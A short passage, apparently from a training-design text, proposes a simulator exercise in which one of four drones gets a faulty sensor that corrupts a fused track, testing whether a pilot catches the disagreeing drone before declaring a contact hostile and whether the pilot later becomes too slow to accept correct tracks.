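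Instructors could give one of four simulated drones a faulty sensor and let its error enter the fused track, so that the pilot sees a single convincing "hostile" contact. The pilot would have to find the drone that disagrees with the others before declaring the contact hostile. Instructors could then repeat the mission with four working drones to check whether the pilot had become too slow to accept a correct track.
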